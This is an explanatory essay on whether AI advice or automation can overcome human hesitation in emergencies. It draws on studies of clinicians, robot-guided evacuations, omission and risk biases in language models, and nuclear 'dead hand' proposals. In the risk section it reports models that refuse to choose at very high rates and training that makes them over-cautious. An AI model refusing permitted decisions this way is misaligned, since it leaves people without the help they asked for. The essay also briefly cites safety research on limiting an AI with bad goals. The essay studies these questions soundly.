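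Showing the plume commander a recommendation before she has looked at the wind map would probably save time, but it would also make her less useful as a check on the machine. Showing it after she has formed a view protects her judgement, but if that view is bad and she has only a minute left, she will probably keep it.

### Information or a recommendation

A machine can also organise the facts without recommending a decision. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two approaches with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and had limited time to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, both or neither. Some cases had no AI support. In others, an AI display summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter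 of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. Information alone made no measurable difference. The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was also inconclusive, so the improvement can't be clearly attributed to the recommendations.

Some of the gain may not have come from the recommendations themselves. When clinicians in the recommendation condition chose their final answer before the recommendation appeared, they were right 64% of the time. With information alone, final answers chosen at the same stage were right 55% of the time, although the two displays had offered the same kind of help up to that point. The gap could be due to chance. It may also arise partly because wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted among the early answers.

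Wrong recommendations did little damage. Of the 71 that appeared while clinicians were still working on a case, only two prompted a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Correct recommendations prompted 15 switches from wrong to right. Most of the clinicians had already made up their minds by the time they saw the advice, so it worked as a second opinion. One emergency doctor said that disagreeing with a recommendation was useful even when the recommendation was wrong, because it forced a pause to think. A surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting".

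The clinicians also ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions, about 1%, and the type of support made no measurable difference to how quickly they answered. The advice in this experiment therefore helped people choose better, but there was almost no hesitation for it to reduce. The decisions were familiar to the clinicians, who were trained to make them, and concerned a fictional child. A commander facing an unfamiliar disaster might hesitate much more.

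Even so, in a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on to the next case before it appeared. Showing it sooner would mean basing it on less information. A radiology program can analyse a scan before the doctor opens it, but in an emergency the machine often receives information at the same time as the team, or later.

### When more is at stake

High stakes might protect people from bad advice by making them take more care. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI system that was wrong on 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, with a possible bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening, with £4.50 at risk and a stricter standard for keeping it.

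The high-stakes group took longer over the AI-assisted diagnoses but was no more accurate, and it made mistakes more often when the AI was wrong. The stakes were only £4.50, far lower than in a fire, and participants faced no deadline. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people will automatically think harder and spot the machine's mistakes when more is at stake.

The study also shows that the same person can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, the typical low-stakes participant took the correct advice 61% of the time and the typical high-stakes participant 67%. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer only 42% and 33% of the time, respectively. The differences between the groups on these two measures could be chance, but both groups often rejected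 good advice and accepted bad advice. Telling people to trust the machine more would lead them to accept more of both.

Johnson also found that, with low stakes, people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Their odds of keeping it roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. With high stakes, the estimates imply that extra time no longer helped (3.09 × 0.32 is about 1), although Johnson describes these participants as increasingly deferring to wrong advice the longer they took.

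Johnson suggests that decision inertia may explain the result, as may people feeling less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. If inertia is the cause, a tired person accepts the machine's answer so that she can stop deliberating. That is plausible for a commander too, but the experiment didn't test it. Harder images could also have made people both slower and more willing to defer to the machine.

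### Advice that ends hesitation

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closest to testing whether advice stops people avoiding a decision. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the AI model they used almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be sensible.

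| Experiment | Reward for accuracy | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 10 cents, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | None | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 10 cents, with reminders | 39% | 7% |

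When no rewards were offered, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Their confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose with AI from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Some participants must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. Monetary rewards helped a little. People asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

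The AI's advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though declining to answer was often the best choice available. In the third experiment, with money at stake, people were wrong on about 32% of questions without AI and about 76% with it. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. This bears directly on the argument for advising hesitant commanders, because measuring only whether people reached a decision would make the AI look like a great success.

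Saying "I don't know" in the quiz carried no penalty, but in an emergency, a commander who declines to choose leaves people in the path of the smoke. Advice that ends her hesitation therefore has some value even if it is imperfect, and the expected-loss model from earlier can quantify that value.

In the smoke-alarm case, the commander's expected loss was 26.6 units when she responded 60% of the time, with error rates of 10% for real dangers and 20% for false alarms. Suppose that advice gets her to respond 95% of the time, but she copies some of the machine's mistakes:

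- If her error rates rise to 20% and 30%, the expected loss falls to 20.6 units, so the advice is worth having.
- If they rise to 30% and 40%, the loss is 28.2 units, and she would do better with no advice at all.

So it isn't enough to know that advice makes people faster or more decisive. Fallback automation, at 18.6 units in the same case, does better than either version because it makes the choice only when she hasn't made one.

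The quiz has other limits. The model was unusually bad at these questions by design, and stronger models the researchers tried got most of them right. Nobody knows yet whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually correct, when stopping would often be justified. The quiz also had no deadline, but Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, and time pressure did not remove the effect.

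### Following a robot in a fire

GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire staged by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. Volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. On the way, some saw it go to the wrong room and travel in circles, and an experimenter told others that it had broken down. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit the volunteers had come in through.

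Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. CBS News reports that people had been less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. People began to doubt the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the fire, but some still followed its directions.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. The way out they knew was full of smoke, and a machine labelled as an emergency guide was pointing somewhere else. They could reasonably have thought that the building's managers had put it there to guide people out in an emergency.

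In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, a robot's advice plainly contradicted what people could see. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five followed it. The Korean news story *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes the experiment. About 300 students explored a virtual copy of a real laboratory, accurate down to the red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the other scenario, a shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

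In one study, a robot lost its way twice and said so before an emergency began. When it then told people to follow it, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. A humanoid robot led 69% of people into danger, compared with 49% for a less human-looking one. A robot's shape doesn't show whether it can find the way out, so a gap that large suggests that people were responding to something other than its reliability. People who already liked robots were more likely to follow.

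Then the robot shut down, and every participant fled or hid. They could evidently recognise the danger and knew how to respond, so the robot seems to have displaced a judgement they could make themselves. Since the danger was virtual and could not hurt them, they may also have seen following the robot as their task in the experiment and stopped when that task ended.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared the same evacuation in a real building and a virtual one, and found that people chose similar exits, took similar times and trusted the robot to a similar degree. But the real evacuation was also staged, so the comparison can't show what people would do if they thought they might die. A test of whether people overtrust machines in particular would also need a human guide who made the same mistakes, because people might follow a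 human the wrong way just as often.

These results seem to conflict with a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. The forecasters had plenty of time and could fall back on their own guesses. In a fire, a person has to move at once, and the robot's route is the only plan available. These differences could explain why people keep following a robot that has made mistakes, though no experiment has varied time pressure and the availability of an alternative together.

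A machine can also cause the delay it is supposed to prevent. In another study from the same laboratory, more than half of the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay, according to a UC Merced profile.

### When a human check is real

A person who approves a machine's recommendation may have checked it or just passed it on, and the record will look the same either way. The easiest part to work out is whether they had time to check. Suppose the plume commander has until minute 15 to order an evacuation and needs five minutes to look at the wind, ring the power station and think. She can properly check a recommendation that arrives at minute eight but not one that arrives at minute 13, even if the procedure still requires her signature. Hou and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier experiments, in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough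 time to evaluate it afterwards.

She also needs independent information to check the machine's recommendation against. If her screen shows the same faulty sensor reading that the machine used, she will agree with it because of the same error. A call from a firefighter who can see the smoke would help her more than ten minutes of studying the display. The trauma clinicians had an independent check because they followed each case themselves and usually had a view before the recommendation appeared.

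Even with time and information, a human reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose a reviewer choosing between two options rejects half of the machine's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. If the machine is right 70 times in 100, she corrects 15 mistakes and adds 7, so together they get 78 right. If it is right 90 times in 100, she corrects 5 and adds 9, so together they get 86 right, fewer than the machine would alone. At these rates, her review stops helping once the machine is right more than about 83% of the time.

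A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of a good one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, however. It could still be right to keep her if the machine's mistakes would kill people and hers would only waste a few hours. The calculation also requires knowing how often she catches errors, which few organisations know. They could find out by including wrong recommendations in training exercises, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, and counting how many people reject them before the deadline.

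Some emergencies leave too little time for any check, and it is better to admit that. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, typically less than 40 seconds ahead, and tells them to climb or descend. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict late told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed the system, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots still move the controls, but the engineers and regulators who tested the system years earlier did the real review of that decision.

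## Do AI models avoid decisions too?

Delegating a choice to an AI model solves the problem of human hesitation only if the model isn't also biased towards inaction. A model has no career at risk, but it learned from text that people wrote, and its developers then trained it to be helpful and harmless, which could lead it to treat inaction as the safe answer. When tested on written dilemmas, many language models favour inaction, some much more than others. Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced.

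### Leaving things as they are

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models either played a participant or gave advice. They were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models usually favoured inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants.

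In a second study, with nearly 500 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias, along with a bias toward answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o. Such a model may answer no when asked whether the plume commander should order an evacuation, and no again when asked whether she should leave the residents where they are, although the two answers contradict each other. People didn't show this second bias. The researchers also compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that the fine-tuning probably causes both biases.

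Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, object that this work used only 13 paired vignettes, a few model families and one kind of moral conflict. Their own test has 218 pairs of scenarios. Both versions in a pair describe the same situation and the same two outcomes, but the default differs. A pair about the smoke plume might read:

- The buses are waiting for your order. Will you send them to evacuate the estate?
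- The buses are about to evacuate the estate and will go unless you stop them. Will you stop them?

A model that favours evacuation should answer yes and then no, while one that favours sheltering should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times leaves the default in place, whatever it is, and Lee and colleagues count that as omission bias. They count two yeses as action bias.

| Model | Inaction both times (omission bias) | Action both times (action bias) | Consistent |
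|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
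| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had very little, but it intervened both times in almost a quarter of the pairs, so its answers still depended heavily on the default.

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary dilemmas. To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had an AI model answer as five moral philosophers, and kept only the scenarios on which at least two of them consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main experiment showed omission bias on 30% of the chosen pairs on average, but on only about 12% of a sample of the rejected pairs.

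Some of the apparent omission bias in the first column may just be a tendency to say "no", because "no" is always the answer that leaves things alone in this test. Cheung and colleagues had already found this tendency, with GPT-4o as the exception, and GPT-4o has the lowest rate in the table. The test also had no human participants, so it can't confirm that models are worse than humans.

There is less evidence on status quo bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 30,000 problems covering status quo bias, anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates. Adding a trigger for one of these biases moved the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. This shift is modest, and because it is averaged over four biases, it is weak evidence about status quo bias alone. The order of the options had a much larger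 effect in another part of the benchmark, where all three models answered opinion questions by picking the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. If a designer lists "wait for more information" first, a model could choose it because of its position, and the designer could easily mistake that choice for caution.

### Remedies that trade one bias for another

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the eight models in their main experiment. Asking the models to think step by step reduced omission bias the most. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering reduced it somewhat less, and the other two prompts made it worse.

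| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Lee and colleagues suspect that when a model commits early to inaction, it then uses its reasoning to defend that answer. With both harmful prompts, the model had to give a tentative answer first.

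Even the best prompt, which cut omission bias by 16 points on average, raised action bias by 8, so consistency improved by only 8 points. Some models did worse. When Llama 3.1 70B had to state a principle first, its omission bias fell from 11% to 1%, but its action bias rose from 5% to 19% and its consistency dropped from 84% to 79%. The same prompt made Llama 3.1 8B far more passive, with omission bias on 90% of pairs.

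Warning models about bias can also make them less accurate. When Huang and colleagues told models not to rely on a mental shortcut, their preference for the first option fell greatly, but accuracy dropped by about 4% on the problems that include status quo bias. Changing the models' internal activity worked better. The researchers compared this activity on biased and neutral prompts, found the direction in which it differed, and pushed against that direction as the model answered. This cut biased responses by 26% to 32%. It did almost no harm to Llama's other abilities, but using it against judgement biases in Qwen lowered scores on other tests by as much as 19 points.

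### How much risk a model will take

A model could also stall because it is risk-averse. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) covers research by the engineer Eric Jing Du and colleagues, who were due to present it at NeurIPS in December. Their earlier paper, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment in detail. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3 Max) and 100 people flew a simulated drone through unpredictable wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money between investments.

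In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. They then estimated how bold each model was at each level of perceived danger. These estimates distinguish a model that misjudges a danger from one that rates it accurately but proceeds anyway. For the plume, a better sensor might help the first model but not the second.

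Most models gave similar answers when tested again under the same conditions, and five of the six ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues treat it as an exception, but with only six models, setting one aside removes a lot of the evidence. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had no statistically significant relation to the other two. Flying the drone is probably the most like an emergency of the three tasks, so a cautious record in finance would be a poor reason to trust a model to handle the smoke.

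The models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Du told the university's news service that the models varied widely, as people do, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower range unless the later work used a more varied set of models. He also said that training on human feedback changed models' attitudes significantly, and that experts who read decision logs without knowing which model had written them often misjudged how risky the model was.

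Risk aversion can lead a model to act, though. In the triage task, the cautious choice was to give a patient more urgent care, and in the drone task it was to use more moves to correct for the wind. A risk-averse model in charge of responding to the plume might order an evacuation at the first sign of smoke and cause many false alarms.

More recent models seem less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number of tokens for certain. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 treated it as worth about 7.6 and GPT-5.1 about 9.3, while GPT-5.6's choices were risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 also hardly changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question or reversed the options.

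Anthropic's models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk, and its answers shifted more with the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose at very high rates, which resembles a commander who won't decide more closely than anything else in these experiments. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are drifting towards extremes, with some refusing too much and others treating every choice as arithmetic, even when it involves legal or moral limits. The arithmetic would suit the expected-loss model if somebody had assigned the right loss to each outcome. But if nobody had included the frail residents in those losses, an AI model that decides this way might leave them out too.

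Training probably explains the difference. Ouyang and Yun studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more averse to risk, and that prompts did not remove this caution. Some safety researchers want models to be more risk-averse. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, explain that an AI that turned out to have bad goals would be less dangerous if it preferred small, safe gains to big gambles for resources. A developer could in principle train a model to be cautious about acquiring resources but quick to raise an alarm. The developer would have to test whether these traits stay separate after training, because caution learned in one setting can spread to others.

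### Deciding too late

A model can be perfectly willing to act and still act too late. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, devised a way to measure the two problems separately. They trained a small AI model to copy a scripted expert in a shooting game, then had three players play the same games:

1. The script plays and acts at once.
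2. The same script plays, but before each action it waits as long as the AI model's server takes to reply.
3. The AI model plays.

Any drop in accuracy from the first player to the second comes from waiting, and any further drop from the second to the third comes from worse decisions. On one computer, waiting lowered shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points in three studies, and worse decisions lowered it by about as much again. On a second computer that ran the game more smoothly, waiting had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Extra training on situations the model had got itself into improved its decisions but did not reduce the waiting.

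Shin and colleagues also used a simulated conveyor belt, where the system had 400 milliseconds to decide about each part before it reached the gate. If the decision came late, the default applied. Once the delay passed 400 milliseconds, a good policy did exactly as badly as a bad one, so better training would not have helped. Conversely, making a model faster gains nothing if its answers already arrive in time.

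The AI model in these experiments was tiny and usually decided in about two milliseconds. Language models are much slower. Shin and colleagues mention one that reasons about images and needs about 1.5 seconds per response, which would be far too slow for the conveyor or for emergency braking. The delay would hardly matter in an evacuation with a 15-minute window. Step-by-step reasoning, the best remedy for omission bias in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, also takes extra time, so it is more practical in a slow emergency than a fast one.

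Tests that pause the world while the model thinks can hide this problem. A common method of converting thinking time into game time predicted almost no loss for the small model, but its accuracy in live play was 14.8 points lower. Measures of response time would also miss an AI agent that answered every prompt within seconds but kept asking for one more smoke reading until the window closed at minute 15. This would be decision inertia, which yes-or-no dilemmas can't reveal because they force an immediate answer.

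### Triage when experts disagree

The US defence research agency, DARPA, has a programme called In the Moment for choices that have no agreed right answer. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) noted that two experienced commanders may decide differently in the same situation. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme aims to build algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, and to score how closely the algorithms match those people. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

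Early work used small language models that are long out of date. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) reports attempts to steer Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2 towards high or low levels of attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing such models side by side, again using a version of Mistral 7B.

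In the system built by the contractor Kitware, a formula makes the choice, not the language model. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the formula picks the option closest to the target. For example, if the target for risk aversion is 0.8, and the model rates ordering an evacuation at 0.5 and waiting for a laboratory result at 0.9, the formula picks waiting.

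This invented case shows a danger in having algorithms copy people. If the commander being copied tends to stall, an algorithm that matches her well will stall too, and she may trust it more because it agrees with her.

Kitware says that in the first phase, which used computer-generated patients, its aligned systems did better than baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. The second phase, which began in April 2025, adds cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions without a person supervising each one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026) describes that phase as still under way.

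The second phase aims to raise a figure from 60% to 85%, but Kitware's two accounts define the figure differently. In one, it is how often people prefer to delegate to an aligned system over a baseline system, and in the other, it is the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. A person could prefer the aligned system every time and still not want either system to decide, so the first measure is much weaker evidence of trust. Neither figure shows whether patients would do better. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) presents the link between alignment and delegation as a hypothesis about trust, and steering people to delegate more is only useful if the algorithm is trustworthy.

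### From written answers to real alarms

Answers to written dilemmas are weak evidence of what a deployed agent would do. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral answers. Newer models may be steadier. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that models trained to reason, unlike ordinary conversational models, are largely insensitive to the order of options and to whether a choice involves gains or losses. But steady answers about lotteries may still not predict how agents behave, and Mikaelson and colleagues say nothing guarantees that theirs will.

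A dilemma also gives the model all the relevant facts and two answers to choose from. An agent watching the plume has to notice the smoke, decide whether the sensors are right and recognize when it has to choose. It could fail to evacuate anyone without ever refusing to do so. A better test would run the agent through simulated emergencies in real time, with the default taking effect if it did nothing, and repeat each one with the default reversed. Testers would count misses, false alarms and late decisions separately.

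They would need all three counts to judge whether a model that acts more readily is an improvement. Suppose a cautious version and a ready version each face 100 real smoke alarms and 100 false ones. Missing toxic smoke counts as 100 units of harm. As before, the fire service rates a needless evacuation at 60 units, and the ambulance service rates it at 150.

| Version | Real alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Total loss (fire service) | Total loss (ambulance service) |
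|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 4,600 | 5,500 |
| Ready | 85 | 30 | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| Better informed | 85 | 10 | 2,100 | 3,000 |

The fire service would want the ready version and the ambulance service the cautious one. Both would prefer the third, which tells real alarms from false ones more accurately. That takes better sensors, better training or more time, and a prompt that says "act decisively" can't provide it. Prompting can sometimes improve judgement as well as willingness to act. Step-by-step reasoning did make models more consistent in moral dilemmas, but those have no false alarms to count. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice, which seems right for an emergency system.

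A designer can also keep the model's reluctance out of the final decision by having the model estimate only the probability that the smoke is toxic. A fixed rule would then order the evacuation once the estimate passed the threshold that the services had agreed. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to try this, because models that rated a danger equally could still act on it differently. The reluctance might still bias the estimates if the model had information that a high number would send frail people out onto the road, so the designer would have to check the estimates against whether the smoke turned out to be toxic.

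## Does the argument extend to lethal force and nuclear weapons?

A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way may have only minutes to respond, and nobody alive has made that decision in a real attack. If people delay when they see smoke, they might well delay here too. But a false alarm would do more harm here than anywhere else, and past warnings, air defence and simulated crises give little reason to think that machines would avoid one.

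### The case for an automated response

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that the United States may need a computer system that can order a nuclear response. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. The paper quotes an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

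In that time, people have to detect the attack, decide whether it is real, choose a response and send the order. Lowther and McGiffin fear "confusion and paralysis" as well as a lack of time. They add that deterrence depends on what an adversary expects. If its leaders think the president will be dead, cut off or still deliberating when the missiles land, they may decide that a surprise attack could work.

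Their proposed system would work like this:

1. The president decides in advance which response should follow which kind of attack.
2. An AI system detects an attack.
3. It selects the approved response that fits.
4. It directs that response.

"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" is more tentative about automating the nuclear response than its title suggests. It admits that AI's failures are "numerous", and that a system can't learn from repeated nuclear wars as a Go program learns from repeated games. It also describes three alternatives: building forces that can survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and putting adversaries under the same time pressure.

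Short flight times and hesitation are different problems. Suppose that confirming an attack takes four minutes and sending an order takes three. With a 15-minute flight, the president has eight minutes to decide and might waste them. With a six-minute flight, even a president who decided instantly couldn't respond before impact. Research on commanders who stall is relevant only to the first case.

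Both cases also assume that the president must launch before the missiles land. If enough submarines would survive, she can retaliate hours or days later, and she loses much less by waiting to find out whether the warning is true. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But a retaliatory launch doesn't stop missiles already in the air. At most it might destroy weapons the attacker had held back. An automated response would save those Americans mainly by deterring the attack.

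### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

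A person therefore still had to make the last decision. Lowther and McGiffin, drawing on a history by the journalist David Hoffman, say the launch became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders gave the order. They also cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who says the system still works.

Perimeter is a weaker precedent for their proposal than it appears, as they partly acknowledge. It responded to explosions, whereas their system would act on its own assessment of missiles still in flight. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader with an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate even if he died. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, which makes little sense if its main purpose was to frighten the Americans.

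Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked 800 British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher.

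Among 117 members of the British Parliament, automation made no measurable difference to the estimated chance of a launch, which was about 39% either way. But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when a computer controlled the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

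This gives Lowther and McGiffin's argument some support, but in the experiment automation helped a country that was invading its neighbour. If automated threats work, aggressors have as much reason as defenders to build such systems. The participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, and a real adversary might not believe that it was.

### False warnings and shorter fuses

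Every publicly known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. In 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American screens as a massive Soviet strike, and officers found nothing when they checked the sensors directly. In 1980, a faulty computer chip produced reports of hundreds of incoming missiles. In 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

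Engineers can test sensors on known missile launches. But they have several false warnings and no true ones from which to estimate how likely a warning is to be real, so the base-rate problem is at its worst here.

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. In the expected-loss model, that makes the loss from acting on a false alarm enormous, while the loss from missing a real attack is smaller than it looks because retaliation doesn't undo the attack. A machine would have to be almost certain of an attack before it was right to launch, and no one has the data to show that such certainty would be justified.

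Automation on one side also puts pressure on the other. If Russian leaders knew that an American system would launch within a minute of a warning, they would have to fear American false alarms as well as their own. They would have less time to explain an accident by telephone, and more reason to automate their own response or to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin's third alternative, placing missiles close to an adversary, would deliberately impose on that adversary the time pressure they want to relieve at home. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

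### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report warnings to his superiors, and he told them this one was a false alarm.

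He was not certain, but he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had sat staring at the screen for several seconds, unable to move. He apparently froze, then decided to report the warning as a false alarm, a decision he would have had to answer for if he had been wrong. A machine that passed on every high-confidence warning would have responded faster but relayed a false one.

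The Petrov case doesn't show that people judge warnings well. Petrov himself thought that other officers might have reported an attack. An engineer could also have written Petrov's reasons into a program, by having it reject any warning of a small attack that radar didn't confirm. And nobody knows whether a report from Petrov would have led to war, since his superiors might have rejected the warning too.

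### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but never fired in self-defence, and the Navy held the captain responsible.

Fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the same region when an Iran Air Airbus took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for a fighter, called it repeatedly by radio and got no answer. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing, and the plane was transmitting a civilian code. The captain let the plane come closer than the distance at which he had first planned to shoot, then gave the order to fire. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes, and all 290 people on board died.

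He waited for more information without stalling, but the information he received was wrong. Having a person in charge throughout did not protect the passengers.

The computer's correct altitude reading is not enough reason to conclude that it should have made the decision. One later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, which really was descending. If so, Aegis helped to cause the confusion. An automatic system might also have fired at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship without answering.

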